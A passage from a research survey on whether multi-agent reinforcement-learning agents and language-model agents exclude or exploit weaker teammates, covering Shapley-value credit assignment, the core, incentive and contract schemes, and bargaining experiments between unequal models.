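The Shapley division passes this test. A and B together receive 15.33, more than the 14 they could make without C. A and C together receive 10.33, more than the 9 they could make without B. No member would do better alone.

The core usually contains many divisions. In this example, C's share can be anything from 1, which it could make by itself, to 4, which is what remains after A and B take the 14 they could make together. The most even division in the core is 7, 7 and 4, which gives C more than the Shapley value does. An equal split of 6 each is outside the core because A and B would receive only 12 between them. So splitting a reward equally among the whole team gives fast agents a reason to leave if they can.

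If the three agents actually pooled their earnings and divided them by the Shapley value, driving C away would reduce A's share from 7.67 to 7, because A and B would then split 14 equally.

A would still have a motive to make C useless to others, because A's share grows as the amount B and C can earn without A shrinks. If A hid a tool that B and C need when they work as a pair, their joint value might fall from 9 to 7. A's share would then rise to 8.33 and C's would fall to 2.33, although all three together would still make 18.

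### When the slow agent gets in the way

Now suppose C blocks the path when all three work together, which lowers their total. The values of the smaller coalitions stay the same.

| All three make | Shapley share of A and of B | Shapley share of C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7.67 | 2.67 | 15.33 |
| 16 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 14.00 |
| 15 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 13.33 |
| 13 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 12.00 |

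If all three together earn 13, the Shapley value gives A and B 12 between them, but they can earn 14 without C. No other division of the 13 would keep them in the group either, because A and B need at least 14 and C needs at least the 1 it can make by itself. The core is therefore empty, and A and B gain by excluding C.

In this case exclusion also increases output. A and B make 14 without C, and C makes 1 elsewhere, for a total of 15. C gets 1, the same as its Shapley value, but only if it has somewhere else to work. In an orchard with one patch of trees, an agent that the others drive out gets nothing.

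In the row for 15, the three agents lose nothing by merging, because A and B's 14 plus C's 1 is also 15. The core is still empty, because the three pairs have claims of 14, 9 and 9, and a total below 16 can't satisfy them all.

Game theorists call a game superadditive if two separate groups never earn less by merging. The game with a total of 15 has this property. Convexity is a stronger condition:

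$$v(S \cup T) + v(S \cap T) \geq v(S) + v(T) \quad \text{for all coalitions } S \text{ and } T.$$

In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it, and the Shapley value always lies in the core. With a total of 18, the game is convex because C adds 1 by itself, 3 to one fast agent and 4 to both, and A and B also add more as the group grows. With a total of 15, C adds 1, 3 and then only 1, so the game is not convex and the Shapley value is no longer guaranteed to lie in the core.

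A slow agent is therefore safest where each extra worker makes the others more productive. In a crowded orchard it is more likely to get in the others' way, and if it does, dividing rewards by contribution gives them no reason to keep it.

### From shares to training signals

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the Shapley value with credit assignment, the problem of working out which agents earned a team's reward. It also matches the core with the stability of a credit scheme.

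Like a shared reward, this credit is only a number used in training, so it gives C no apples. It does give C a clearer signal about which of its actions helped, which should also make C less likely to become a lazy agent.

The first difficulty is cost. For each agent, the Shapley formula sums over $2^{n-1}$ coalitions, which is four for a team of three and more than 500,000 for a team of 20. The values also change with every situation in the game. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Q-Value*, avoid most of this work by sampling:

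1. Each agent acts, and the team receives one reward.
2. For agent $i$, the algorithm draws a random order of joining. The agents that come before $i$ form the coalition.
3. A neural network receives the state of the game and the actions of $i$ and the coalition, with zeros in place of all other actions. It estimates $i$'s marginal contribution directly.
4. The average of $M$ such estimates is agent $i$'s Shapley Q-value.
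5. Training adjusts the networks until the sum of all agents' values predicts the team's reward plus the discounted sum at the next step.
6. Each agent's policy shifts towards actions that raise its own value.

Larger samples made learning faster in a navigation task, but a sample size of one ($M = 1$) ended up nearly as good, so Wang and colleagues used it in their other tests. One of these was a traffic simulation in which cars must cross junctions without colliding. On the hardest version, with up to 20 cars, the method completed 87.0% of episodes without a collision, compared with 85.3% for the best other method. On the easiest version, it did slightly worse than the best method.

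The paper also tested whether the credits were fair. In a chase with three predators, a predator's credit rose as it got closer to the prey, with a correlation of 0.32 between credit and inverse distance, compared with 0.13 for the next best method. By this standard, it is fair to give less credit to a slow predator, which would usually be further from the prey. None of the tests gave one teammate a handicap.

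The fifth step checks only the sum of the credits, which is a problem if anyone wants to use them as wages. If the networks added 2 to C's value in every situation and subtracted 2 from A's, the prediction would be just as good. Such a shift does no harm in training, because an agent's policy depends only on how its credit changes with its actions. But a wage would be based on the level of the credit, which could be almost anything.

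### Equal credit for doing one's best

*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a related method that learns the value of each action available to each agent. Like the value decomposition described earlier, it adds up the agents' values to predict the team's future reward. But when an agent takes an action other than its best one, the algorithm first multiplies that action's value by a learned factor, which it estimates from randomly sampled coalitions.

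SHAQ learned to coordinate eight predators, which had to attack prey in pairs and lost points for attacking alone. It also beat every other method on five of six harder battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of team combat tasks, and came second on the sixth.

Wang and colleagues examined the credits given to three soldiers in a simpler battle. A soldier that was out of range and facing away from the enemy received 0.84, which they describe as close to zero, while the two that were fighting received more. When all three followed their best policies, their credits were almost identical.

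The theory behind SHAQ predicts this equality, because it assigns each agent $1/n$ of the team's value when everyone takes their best action, regardless of role. This would help a weaker member. In the worked example, C would get 6 credits for doing its best, instead of 2.67 under the Shapley value. The Shapley value gives C less because C contributes less than A even at its best. We can't tell from the battle which division SHAQ would produce in an unequal team, because the three soldiers are the same type and the Shapley value also gives identical agents equal shares.

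Both papers claim that their credits lie in the core, so that no agent would want to leave. But the games they call "convex" need only be superadditive. The example with a total of 15 is superadditive and its core is empty, so the claim doesn't hold in general.

### Credit by the core

In *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the core may be empty in realistic tasks. Their method, CORA, therefore relaxes every coalition's claim by the same amount $\epsilon$, which it makes as small as possible.

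CORA divides a team's advantage, which is how much better or worse a joint action turned out than the team's current policies would do on average. Each training update works as follows:

1. Sample a set of coalitions.
2. For each coalition $S$, estimate the advantage $A_S$ of its members' latest actions, assuming that everyone else keeps following their current policy.
3. Find individual credits $A_i$ that add up to the team's advantage and satisfy $\sum_{i \in S} A_i \geq A_S - \epsilon$ for every sampled coalition. Among the candidates, favour a small $\epsilon$ and, to a lesser extent, credits that are close to one another.
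4. Update each agent's policy using its own credit.

The algorithm estimates $A_S$ by averaging over many possible actions of the agents outside the coalition. It makes two estimates with separate networks and uses the lower one, so that a chance overestimate doesn't distort the credits.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two agents. The first tries an action that would normally gain the team 5 points, and the second tries one that would normally lose 5. Together the actions lose 5, so if the agents share the signal, both receive $-5$ and the first learns to avoid a good action. CORA gives the first agent $+2.5$ and the second $-7.5$, with $\epsilon = 2.5$.

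This protects a competent agent from a partner's mistakes and puts more of the blame on the partner. A weaker member that makes more mistakes would receive more of these large penalties. The penalties would be useful if the member could learn to do better, but otherwise they would only discourage it from trying new actions.

The penalty on uneven credits helps the weaker member. In the worked example, it would favour the 7, 7 and 4 division over the Shapley value. When the total is 13 and the core is empty, the smallest workable $\epsilon$ is 2, and the only division left is 6, 6 and 1, which is also the Shapley division. A and B could still earn 2 more by leaving, so relaxing the core makes the calculation possible but doesn't remove the reason to exclude C.

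CORA couldn't reveal that reason either, because it doesn't measure what the team would earn if a member were gone. It calculates a coalition's value on the assumption that the other agents carry on as usual, so C is still blocking the path when the algorithm evaluates A and B. The Shapley Q-value has a similar limit, since it replaces the missing agents' actions with zeros but leaves the agents in the game.

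In most experiments, Ji and colleagues sampled about half of all coalitions, which is 15 for five agents and 511 for ten. Each sampled coalition needs its own estimate. In a test with five agents, sampling 10 or 15 coalitions still gave competitive results. Ji and colleagues also proved that the number of samples needed to satisfy nearly all coalitions grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, rather than doubling with each added agent.

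In almost all of the tests, which included simulated robots, StarCraft battles and football, CORA learned faster or scored higher than methods that share the signal. One robot task was an exception. The results are for whole teams and don't show how a weaker member fared.

### Teams whose members change

A method trained on one fixed team may fail when a stranger replaces a familiar partner. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies teams in which the algorithm controls only some of the agents, and the number and behaviour of the rest vary. It turns the Shapley axioms into training rules instead of estimating coalition values.

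For efficiency, the agents' values must add up to the team's value, and each agent is trained on an adjusted reward:

$$R_i = R - \sum_{j \neq i}\bigl(V_j(s_t) - \gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\bigr).$$

$V_j$ is the reward that agent $j$ can expect from now on. Suppose the team has just earned 10 points, and with $\gamma = 1$ the expected future rewards of A and B have fallen by 5 and 3 because those points have already been earned. C's adjusted reward is the remaining 2. For symmetry, the networks treat agents that behave identically in the same way. For additivity, training combines predictions that look different numbers of steps ahead, with one prediction per coalition where possible, which means 7 predictions for three agents and 31 for five. The largest teams have more coalitions than an episode has steps, so the episode's length limits the number of predictions.

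The method beat an earlier one called POAM on three of five tasks and matched it on the two with the largest teams. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the work and tested the method without the efficiency rule. When partners were trained by familiar algorithms but in separate runs, the full set of rules did best on all but the largest task. When partners were trained by unfamiliar algorithms, dropping the efficiency rule often worked as well or better.

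Wang and colleagues state that agents trained under all the rules learn their Shapley values, but this is doubtful for unequal teams because an equal split also satisfies the rules. If every agent's value is $1/n$ of the team's, the values add up to the team's value, and the adjusted reward averages $R/n$, which is consistent with them. The rules don't compare the team with and without C, so they wouldn't move C's credit from 6 towards 2.67. The performance gains may come from other effects of the rules, such as the choice of how far ahead to look.

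### A guaranteed minimum

Credit based purely on contribution can also hurt a weak agent's learning. If the estimates of its contribution are poor, it may go a long time with too little reward to learn from. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, address this with a scheme modelled on a base salary plus a bonus. They split half the team's value equally and divide the other half by the Shapley value:

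$$x_i = \frac{v(N)}{2n} + \frac{\phi_i}{2}.$$

In the worked example, each agent gets a base of 3. A and B each get 6.83 in total, and C gets 4.33, compared with the 2.67 C would get under the Shapley value alone. An agent that contributed nothing would still get the base.

Ding and colleagues state that this division is always in the core of a convex game. The example is convex, but A and B together receive 13.67 and could make 14 without C, so the division is outside the core. The error is in the proof, which uses a base calculated from each coalition's own value and size. That base would be 3.5 each for A and B, but the scheme gives them 3. A smaller base would work here. If the agents split 40% of the total equally and the rest by the Shapley value, C gets exactly 4, the most the core allows.

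A designer who wants to guarantee a weak member a minimum share therefore has to check what the stronger members could earn without that member. If the stronger members can't leave, as in a team of robots with one owner, what they could earn elsewhere doesn't limit the guarantee.

In practice, the algorithm adds a training signal based on the team's reward to one based on the agent's own contribution. It performed best on all 21 simulated tasks tested, most of which involved controlling robot bodies or hands. Performance fell when Ding and colleagues replaced the contribution signal with the team's reward, and also when they used the contribution signal alone. These results support combining the two signals, but the agents on each team shared a single reward, and the results don't include the weakest agent's progress.

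### Agents that choose their own teams

These algorithms divide a common reward, which agents with independent rewards don't have. To apply the algorithms, someone would have to pool the agents' earnings and redistribute them, which is closer to the payments and contracts in the next section.

Self-interested agents may still arrive at similar shares by bargaining. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents of unequal strength that learned independently and kept only their own rewards. Each of five agents has a weight, and a team succeeds if its weights add up to at least 15. The first team to agree on how to split the reward gets it, and everyone else gets nothing.

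In the first of two games, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and how to split the reward. If anyone on the proposed team refuses, the game either goes to another round or ends with nobody getting anything. In the second game, agents move around a grid, gather on coloured patches and announce how much they want. They reach a deal when the agents on one patch are strong enough and their demands don't exceed the reward.

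Here the Shapley value measures bargaining power, and a weak member can have as much of it as a strong one if the others need it just as often. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and governing takes 50. Any two parties can govern together, so all three have a Shapley value of one third.

More often, small differences in strength become larger ones in power. One of the boards in the study has weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Applying the Shapley formula gives:

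| Weight | Share of total weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 6 | 17% | 15% |
| 7 | 20% | 23% |
| 8 | 23% | 23% |
| 9 | 26% | 32% |

The weakest agent can never complete a team of two, so the others rarely need it. Any three agents can complete a team, and a proposer gains nothing by including more, so at least two agents usually get nothing. The Shapley value describes an agent's average payoff over many games, but in a single game the weakest agent will probably get nothing.

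After 500,000 training games on varied boards, the agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values in both games. The main exceptions were boards with large differences in power. There, bargaining still gave the strong agents more than the weak ones, but the gap was somewhat smaller than the Shapley values predict.

To check whether the agents had failed to work out who was powerful, Bachrach and colleagues showed them everyone's Shapley values, and the pattern stayed the same. A more likely cause is that it is hard to find a good strategy while everyone else is also learning. The negotiation rules matter too, because if everyone knows that the current round is the last, the proposer can offer each partner the smallest possible amount, whatever that partner's weight, and keep the rest.

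Speed also matters, at least indirectly. In the grid game, Bachrach and colleagues moved the strongest agent's starting point up to ten squares away from the nearest patch. Its share dropped significantly because the weaker agents had time to make a deal before it arrived. All the agents moved at the same speed, but a slow agent would face the same disadvantage in most games and could lose its share even if the team would have benefited from having it.

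### Two against one

Agents can also team up to defeat another agent. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues studied this in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), using equally able players in games where one player's gain is always another's loss.

Three players compete for one prize, which any two can secure by helping each other. Without an alliance, each can expect a third of the prize. If two ally, they get half each and the third gets nothing. The core is empty, because the excluded player can always offer one of the allies slightly more than half to switch sides.

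An alliance also requires trust, because each ally may win the whole prize by accepting help and giving none in return. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues showed that forming an alliance can therefore be a social dilemma. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learners failed to form alliances, which in effect protected the third player, but they succeeded once they could make binding contracts with each other. A tool that helps agents cooperate can thus also help two of them shut out a third. A slow agent would be an obvious one to exclude if it had less to offer as an ally.

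## Do payments, contracts and sanctions prevent exclusion?

Binding deals can help two agents shut out a third, but they can also keep a slow agent in the orchard. In the earlier worked example, the fast agent gained 2.83 apples by removing a slow rival for 25 steps, and the rival lost 4.17. If the slow agent could give the fast one three apples in exchange for a promise not to shoot, both would do better than if the fast agent shot.

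The slow agent would then keep only 1.17 apples, so the payment prevents exclusion but amounts to extortion. The deal is also possible only because the fast agent forgoes up to 1.33 apples while it aims. If the slow agent picks those apples instead, it loses only 2.83 apples by being removed, exactly what the fast agent gains, so no payment benefits both.

Payments, contracts and sanctions change the rewards for selfish behavior, but the agents remain selfish. Payments and contracts can lead equal agents to cooperate, and bonuses from outside have helped a slower player catch up. Shunning defectors has worked only when at least one agent already tended to cooperate. None of these experiments tested a slow agent sharing an orchard with a fast one that could shoot it.

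### Gifts

The simplest kind of payment is a gift. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let each agent give some of its reward to the others, who share it equally:

$$u_i = r_i - g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j.$$

One experiment let agents give each other gifts in a Stag Hunt. Two agents that hunt together get 2 points each, and an agent that forages gets 1. An agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version. When the loss is 6, hunting is worth the risk only if the partner hunts more than seven times out of eight, so learners often settle for foraging. Pairs that could give gifts learned to hunt together more often. They gave gifts early in training and later stopped.

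The agents stopped giving gifts because an agent in a one-round game always does better by giving nothing. Wang and colleagues proved that agents in such games give no gifts at equilibrium, and that gifting adds no new equilibria in which agents play fixed actions. Gifts can therefore help agents find a good outcome that was already stable, but they can't make cooperation stable in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A slow agent can use gifts to stop a fast agent from shooting only if the game repeats, so that the fast agent can learn that shooting ends the gifts.

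In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent keeps part of its reward and divides the rest among the others, giving each a share based on their relationship. A weak agent's total reward therefore depends partly on how the stronger agents rate it.

### Incentives that stop once they have worked

Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which Jiachen Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains agents to pay one another. Each agent estimates how a payment will change what the recipient learns, and pays when it expects to benefit from that change.

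*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) showed how such payments can lead to exploitation. Two equal agents play a game called Escape Room. If one pulls a lever, it loses 1 point, but the other can then leave through a door and gain 1.1. Independent learners end up staying where they are, which scores zero.

With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever and kept doing so after its partner had stopped paying. The partner collected the whole reward from the door, while the first agent did worse than if it had never cooperated. Chelărescu measures exploitation by this shortfall:

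$$e_i = \max\left(0,\; G_i^{\text{independent}} - G_i^{\text{incentives}}\right),$$

where $G_i$ is the agent's return, including any payments.

When agents could reject payments, both exploitation and cooperation stopped, and both agents went back to scoring zero. This test was difficult because only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents better off. The range is much wider in the original game, where the door is worth 10.

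In Cleanup, one agent picked apples and paid its partner to clean. The picker ended with about −60 points and the cleaner with about 100, while independent learners got about 5 each. When the picker reduced its payments, the cleaner stopped working.

In Cleanup, a slow agent can sell its cleaning. In the earlier example, a fast agent gives up 0.9 apples for each step it spends cleaning and a slow agent gives up 0.1, so a payment of just over 0.1 apples is enough to hire the slow agent. This gives the fast agent a reason to keep the slow one in the group, though on a low wage. If the slow agent also learns slowly, it may keep cleaning for longer after the payments stop.

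### Payments based on gaps in reward

Learned incentives can also fail when the size of the rewards changes. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO agents cooperated in one Prisoner's Dilemma but not after its rewards were rescaled, although greed and fear still gave them the same reasons to defect. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor replies with the gap between its own average reward and the reported one, and both adjust their rewards by that gap. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating after the rewards were rescaled.

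DRIVE would make the same adjustment if the gap in rewards came from skill. Suppose a fast agent steadily earns 9 and a slow one earns 1. If only the fast agent reports, the formula swaps their rewards. If both report, the fast agent gets −7 and the slow one gets 17. The fast agent no longer gains by taking the slow one's apples, but it also has little reason to pick any apples.

### Exchanging a fixed share

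Agents can also agree in advance to exchange part of their rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula from the first section, in which each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and shares out the rest. The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest fraction agents can keep while each still does better by cooperating than by defecting.

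For the two suspects in the first section, the level is two thirds. A suspect who testifies while the other stays silent receives $-3(1-s)$ after the exchange. Staying silent would have given that suspect $-1$, which is better whenever $s$ is below two thirds. The same level applies when the other suspect testifies.

In games with many steps, the level of $s$ has to be found by training agents. Willis and colleagues first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time, and then lowered $s$ in stages. They looked for the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

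| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Fraction kept under equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | not a social dilemma | 0.20 |

In Commons Harvest, average total reward rose abruptly from 295 at $s = 0.33$ to 540 at $s = 0.29$. At $s = 0.29$, an agent still gains 2.5 times as much from an apple it picks itself as from one that another agent picks.

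In Clean Up, reward exchange turned one agent into a full-time cleaner that picked no apples. At $s = 0.25$, the cleaner received an eighth of a point for each apple the others picked. If the other six had picked equal numbers, it would have received about 86% as much as each picker.

But reward exchange doesn't remove every reason for exclusion. In Commons Harvest, a single agent gathered more than seven agents did together. Willis and colleagues point out that under equal sharing, all seven would earn more if six of them stood idle in an empty corner.

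All the agents in these experiments were equally able. Willis and colleagues suggest separate exchange rates for different types of agent as future work. In the orchard example, the fast agent stops gaining from removing the slow one once $s$ falls below about 0.6. At $s = 0.59$, the exchange would raise the slow agent's income over 25 peaceful steps from 4.2 to 5.9 apples and lower the fast agent's from 8.3 to 6.6. The fast agent would earn more by refusing, so someone else would have to impose the exchange.

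### Binding contracts

A contract can tie payments to what agents do. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022; journal version by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), one agent proposes a rule for transferring rewards, and the others can accept or refuse. If they accept, the rule binds everyone.

Suppose the two suspects agree that anyone who testifies against a silent partner must pay that partner 1.5 points. If one of them does so, both end up with −1.5:

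| | Partner silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | −1 | −1.5 |
| Testify | −1.5 | −2 |

Each suspect now does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect.

Haupt and colleagues proved that if agents can see the whole state of the game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium in which they act rationally at every stage gives the group its highest possible total reward. That total can still be divided very unequally, because the agent who proposes the contract takes the entire gain from it and the others get only what they would have had without it.

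A slow agent's bargaining position therefore depends on what happens if nobody signs. In the orchard, it is removed. If the fast agent makes the offer, it can demand almost all of the slow agent's 4.17 apples. If the slow agent makes the offer, it can give the fast agent just over 2.83 and keep about 1.33, which is still less than a third of what it would pick in an orchard without weapons. Cooperative game theory measures this same weakness in bargaining.

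A slow agent can also have bargaining power. In Emergency Merge, one of the test games, a fast ambulance pays slower cars to let it through because they can delay it.

### A principal that can't see ability

A third party, which economists call a principal, can also offer contracts. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this idea to social dilemmas. Its principal looks for the behavior that produces the highest total welfare, then for the smallest payments that will sustain it. It offers each agent a contract on that basis, so an agent that would accept a small payment gets only a small one.

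Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, consider agents of unequal ability. At each step, the principal offers every agent the same share $\alpha$ of what it produces and keeps the rest. Agent $i$ earns

$$\alpha\,\theta_i r_i - c,$$

where $r_i$ is its raw reward, $\theta_i$ is its efficiency and $c$ is the cost of acting. An agent that refuses the contract earns nothing. The principal sees the product $\theta_i r_i$ but not $\theta_i$ itself.

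A principal that wants only its own profit can price out a weak agent. Suppose a strong agent produces 1 per step and a weak one produces $\theta$. The principal has to offer a share of at least $c$ to keep the strong agent and $c/\theta$ to keep both. Since both agents get the same share, keeping the weak one means paying the strong one more too. The principal earns more by keeping both only if

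$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{\theta}\right)(1+\theta) > 1 - c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad \theta^2 > c.$$

With $c = 0.2$, it would rather lose an agent that is less than about 45% as productive as the other.

Tłuczek and colleagues tested several principals in a version of Coins with two agents. Each agent earns 1 point for a coin of its own color and 0.2 for one of the other color, scaled by its efficiency. One principal also valued the agents' combined income, and another was penalized when wealth was unequal among the principal and the two agents. The number in brackets is the weight on the added aim. The poorest party's wealth is the most useful measure of how well a weak agent is protected.

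| Principal | Equality | Total wealth | Wealth of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 44.6 | 18.0 |
| Selfish | 0.20 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share | 0.95 | 45.5 | 11.2 |
| Values agents' income (12) | 0.85 | 43.0 | 6.9 |
| Penalized for inequality (1) | 0.99 | 45.5 | 14.7 |

The penalty for inequality gave the best result of the contracts, with an almost perfectly equal split. But the poorest agent still had more without a principal (18.0), because two parties then divided the wealth instead of three. A principal therefore needs to add something, such as better coordination, to justify its third.

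The penalty covers the principal's own wealth as well as the agents'. If it covered only the agents' wealth, the principal could avoid it by leaving both agents with nothing. Tłuczek and colleagues also make the principal learn much more slowly than the agents. Otherwise the principal would cut the agents' share to zero before they learned to refuse, and they would have no reason to work.

### Bonuses for the slower player

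An outside sponsor can pay a weaker side directly. *Offsetting Unequal Competition through RL-assisted Incentive Schemes* (Koley, Maiti and colleagues, 2022) tested this with players that differed in speed, so the paper is some of the most relevant evidence on a weaker member.

In the game Touch-Mark, two teams of two race to reach either of two landmarks. When a player reaches one first, both members of its team receive 30 points and both opponents lose 30. Players can also bump into opponents to throw them off course. Three of the four players start at the same speed, and one member of the weak team starts slower. A player's top speed rises each time it reaches a landmark, which helps it score again.

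The first scheme gave the weak team a 10% bonus whenever it scored. This briefly balanced the teams' rewards, but then the strong team pulled ahead. The slow player rarely reached a landmark, so it improved much less than the others, and eventually its faster teammate couldn't keep up alone.

The second scheme gave the weak team 30% more points for any score and another 70% if the slow player made it. Each member of the weak team got 60 points when the slow player scored and 39 when its teammate did. The teammate now had a reason to let the slow player try, and the slow player learned to score. The weak team eventually overtook the strong one, because the bonus stayed the same even after the team no longer needed it.

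Koley and colleagues conclude that a bonus has to target the weak player. The second scheme also paid a larger team bonus, so their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of targeting from the effect of paying more. But the slow player didn't practice under the first scheme, which supports their explanation.

They then let the bonuses shrink as the gap closed. The teams' rewards became equal and the bonuses faded away when the gap was measured by how often players reached landmarks. When it was measured by top speed instead, the slow player caught up in speed and lost its bonus, but its team still earned less because the player hadn't yet learned to use its speed well. In another version, a reinforcement learner that had learned how speed relates to performance set the slow player's bonus from speeds alone. It balanced the teams almost as well as the bonuses based on landmark counts.

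These bonuses work because the slow player can improve. A player with a permanent handicap would need them indefinitely. The sponsor also has to know which player is weak.

### Shunning defectors

Agents can punish a defector by refusing to deal with it. In Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this means connecting to cooperators and disconnecting from defectors. Two equal agents play rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Before a round, each agent may choose whether to connect. If either refuses, they don't play and both get 0.

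Each agent has one network that learns when to connect and another that learns when to cooperate. In some runs, Ueshima and colleagues fixed part of one agent's behavior. The table shows the results when agents could choose their connection before every round.

| Fixed behavior of one agent | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | Did not emerge |
| Always cooperates | Emerged, fell, then recovered |
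| Copies its partner's last move | Emerged quickly and lasted |
| Always shuns defectors, but may defect itself | Did not emerge |

An agent that always cooperates gains from a connection only if its partner cooperates more than half the time. By the end of training, such agents chose to connect 63.4% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 39.9% of the time after it had defected. When they could choose whether to connect only before every second round, they connected at nearly the same rate in both cases (32.7% and 28.5%), and cooperation collapsed.

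Shunning defectors failed by itself because the agent doing it could also defect. Both agents soon defected all the time, so neither experienced the benefit of connecting with a cooperator. A defector also loses nothing by connecting, whoever its partner is. Ostracism helped to maintain cooperation only after it was established.

### Low ability or low effort?

Ostracism and the exclusion of a slow agent can look the same to an observer, because tagging removes an agent from the orchard whether the shooter is punishing overpicking or trying to get more apples. The difference is whether the target can end its exclusion by acting differently. A defector can do this by cooperating, but a slow agent can't change its speed. A researcher can test for this difference by changing the target's behavior while keeping its speed fixed, and checking whether the removals stop.

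Ueshima and colleagues gave their agents a clear signal of whether a partner had cooperated, but in most tasks an agent sees only results. Suppose a weak agent always tries to cooperate but succeeds 40% of the time, and its failures hurt its partner as much as defection would. The partner then loses 0.2 points a round on average, as it would with an able agent that defects 60% of the time, and does better by disconnecting. The weak agent loses its chance to earn anything, and it can't learn to behave better because it already always tries to cooperate. Ueshima and colleagues didn't test unequal costs or benefits, which they list as a topic for future work.

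The principal that offers everyone the same share has a similar problem, because an output of 0.5 could come from a weak agent working hard or a strong one working half the time. Tłuczek and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing unequal wealth may not reflect differences in ability or effort. Contract theory has ways to get the missing information, such as asking agents to declare their type or choose from a menu of contracts. But if weak agents get better terms, strong agents have a reason to pose as weak.

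Another approach would be to raise an agent's pay and see whether it produces more. An agent that was holding back should produce more, while one already doing its best can't. The test would be less reliable with learning agents, which may fail to respond only because they haven't discovered a better way to act.

That happened in Externality Mushrooms, where red mushrooms give 1 point to the agent that eats them and green ones give 2 points split among all five agents. Agents trained together from scratch ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, even though Willis and colleagues found that a selfish agent does better by eating green ones, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow. Exchanging rewards didn't help. The agents learned to eat green mushrooms when they began training alone and other players joined one at a time.

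## Do language-model agents treat weaker agents the same way?

In most of the experiments so far, agents began with no knowledge of the game and learned from its rewards. With language models, researchers usually take a trained model, describe the game in a prompt and record what the model does. Its choices reflect its earlier training and the wording of the prompt, and the points it wins don't update its policy.

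The same outcome can therefore have different causes. In Gathering, an agent keeps shooting its rival because it has learned that shooting brings more apples. A language model that gets a good price from a weaker model may bargain the same way with everyone, in which case the price shows only that it is more skilled.

Stronger language models get better deals than weaker ones, but there is little sign that they single out weak partners. Models with extra power over a shared resource often take far more than their share. The clearest exploitation comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning in the game itself. No experiment has yet shown a group of language models excluding a member because it is weak.

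### Bargaining between unequal models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how unequal agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and a Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained on Slack without consulting them.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

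People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

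The participants didn't notice the gap between Opus and Haiku agents. They saw the results of all four runs before rating how fair each deal was, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. A remedy that relies on complaints from the disadvantaged side would miss a gap like this.

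Some of the gap arose before an agent had a partner to exploit. Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone. Opus eventually sold it for $65 and Haiku for $35. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot, and all the volunteers came from one company.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models bargain in simulated sales of real products, such as cars and electronics. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its average discount varied by up to 14.9% depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the choice of buyer made a difference of only 2.6%. In a separate test with six sizes of Qwen2.5, larger versions got better prices in both roles.

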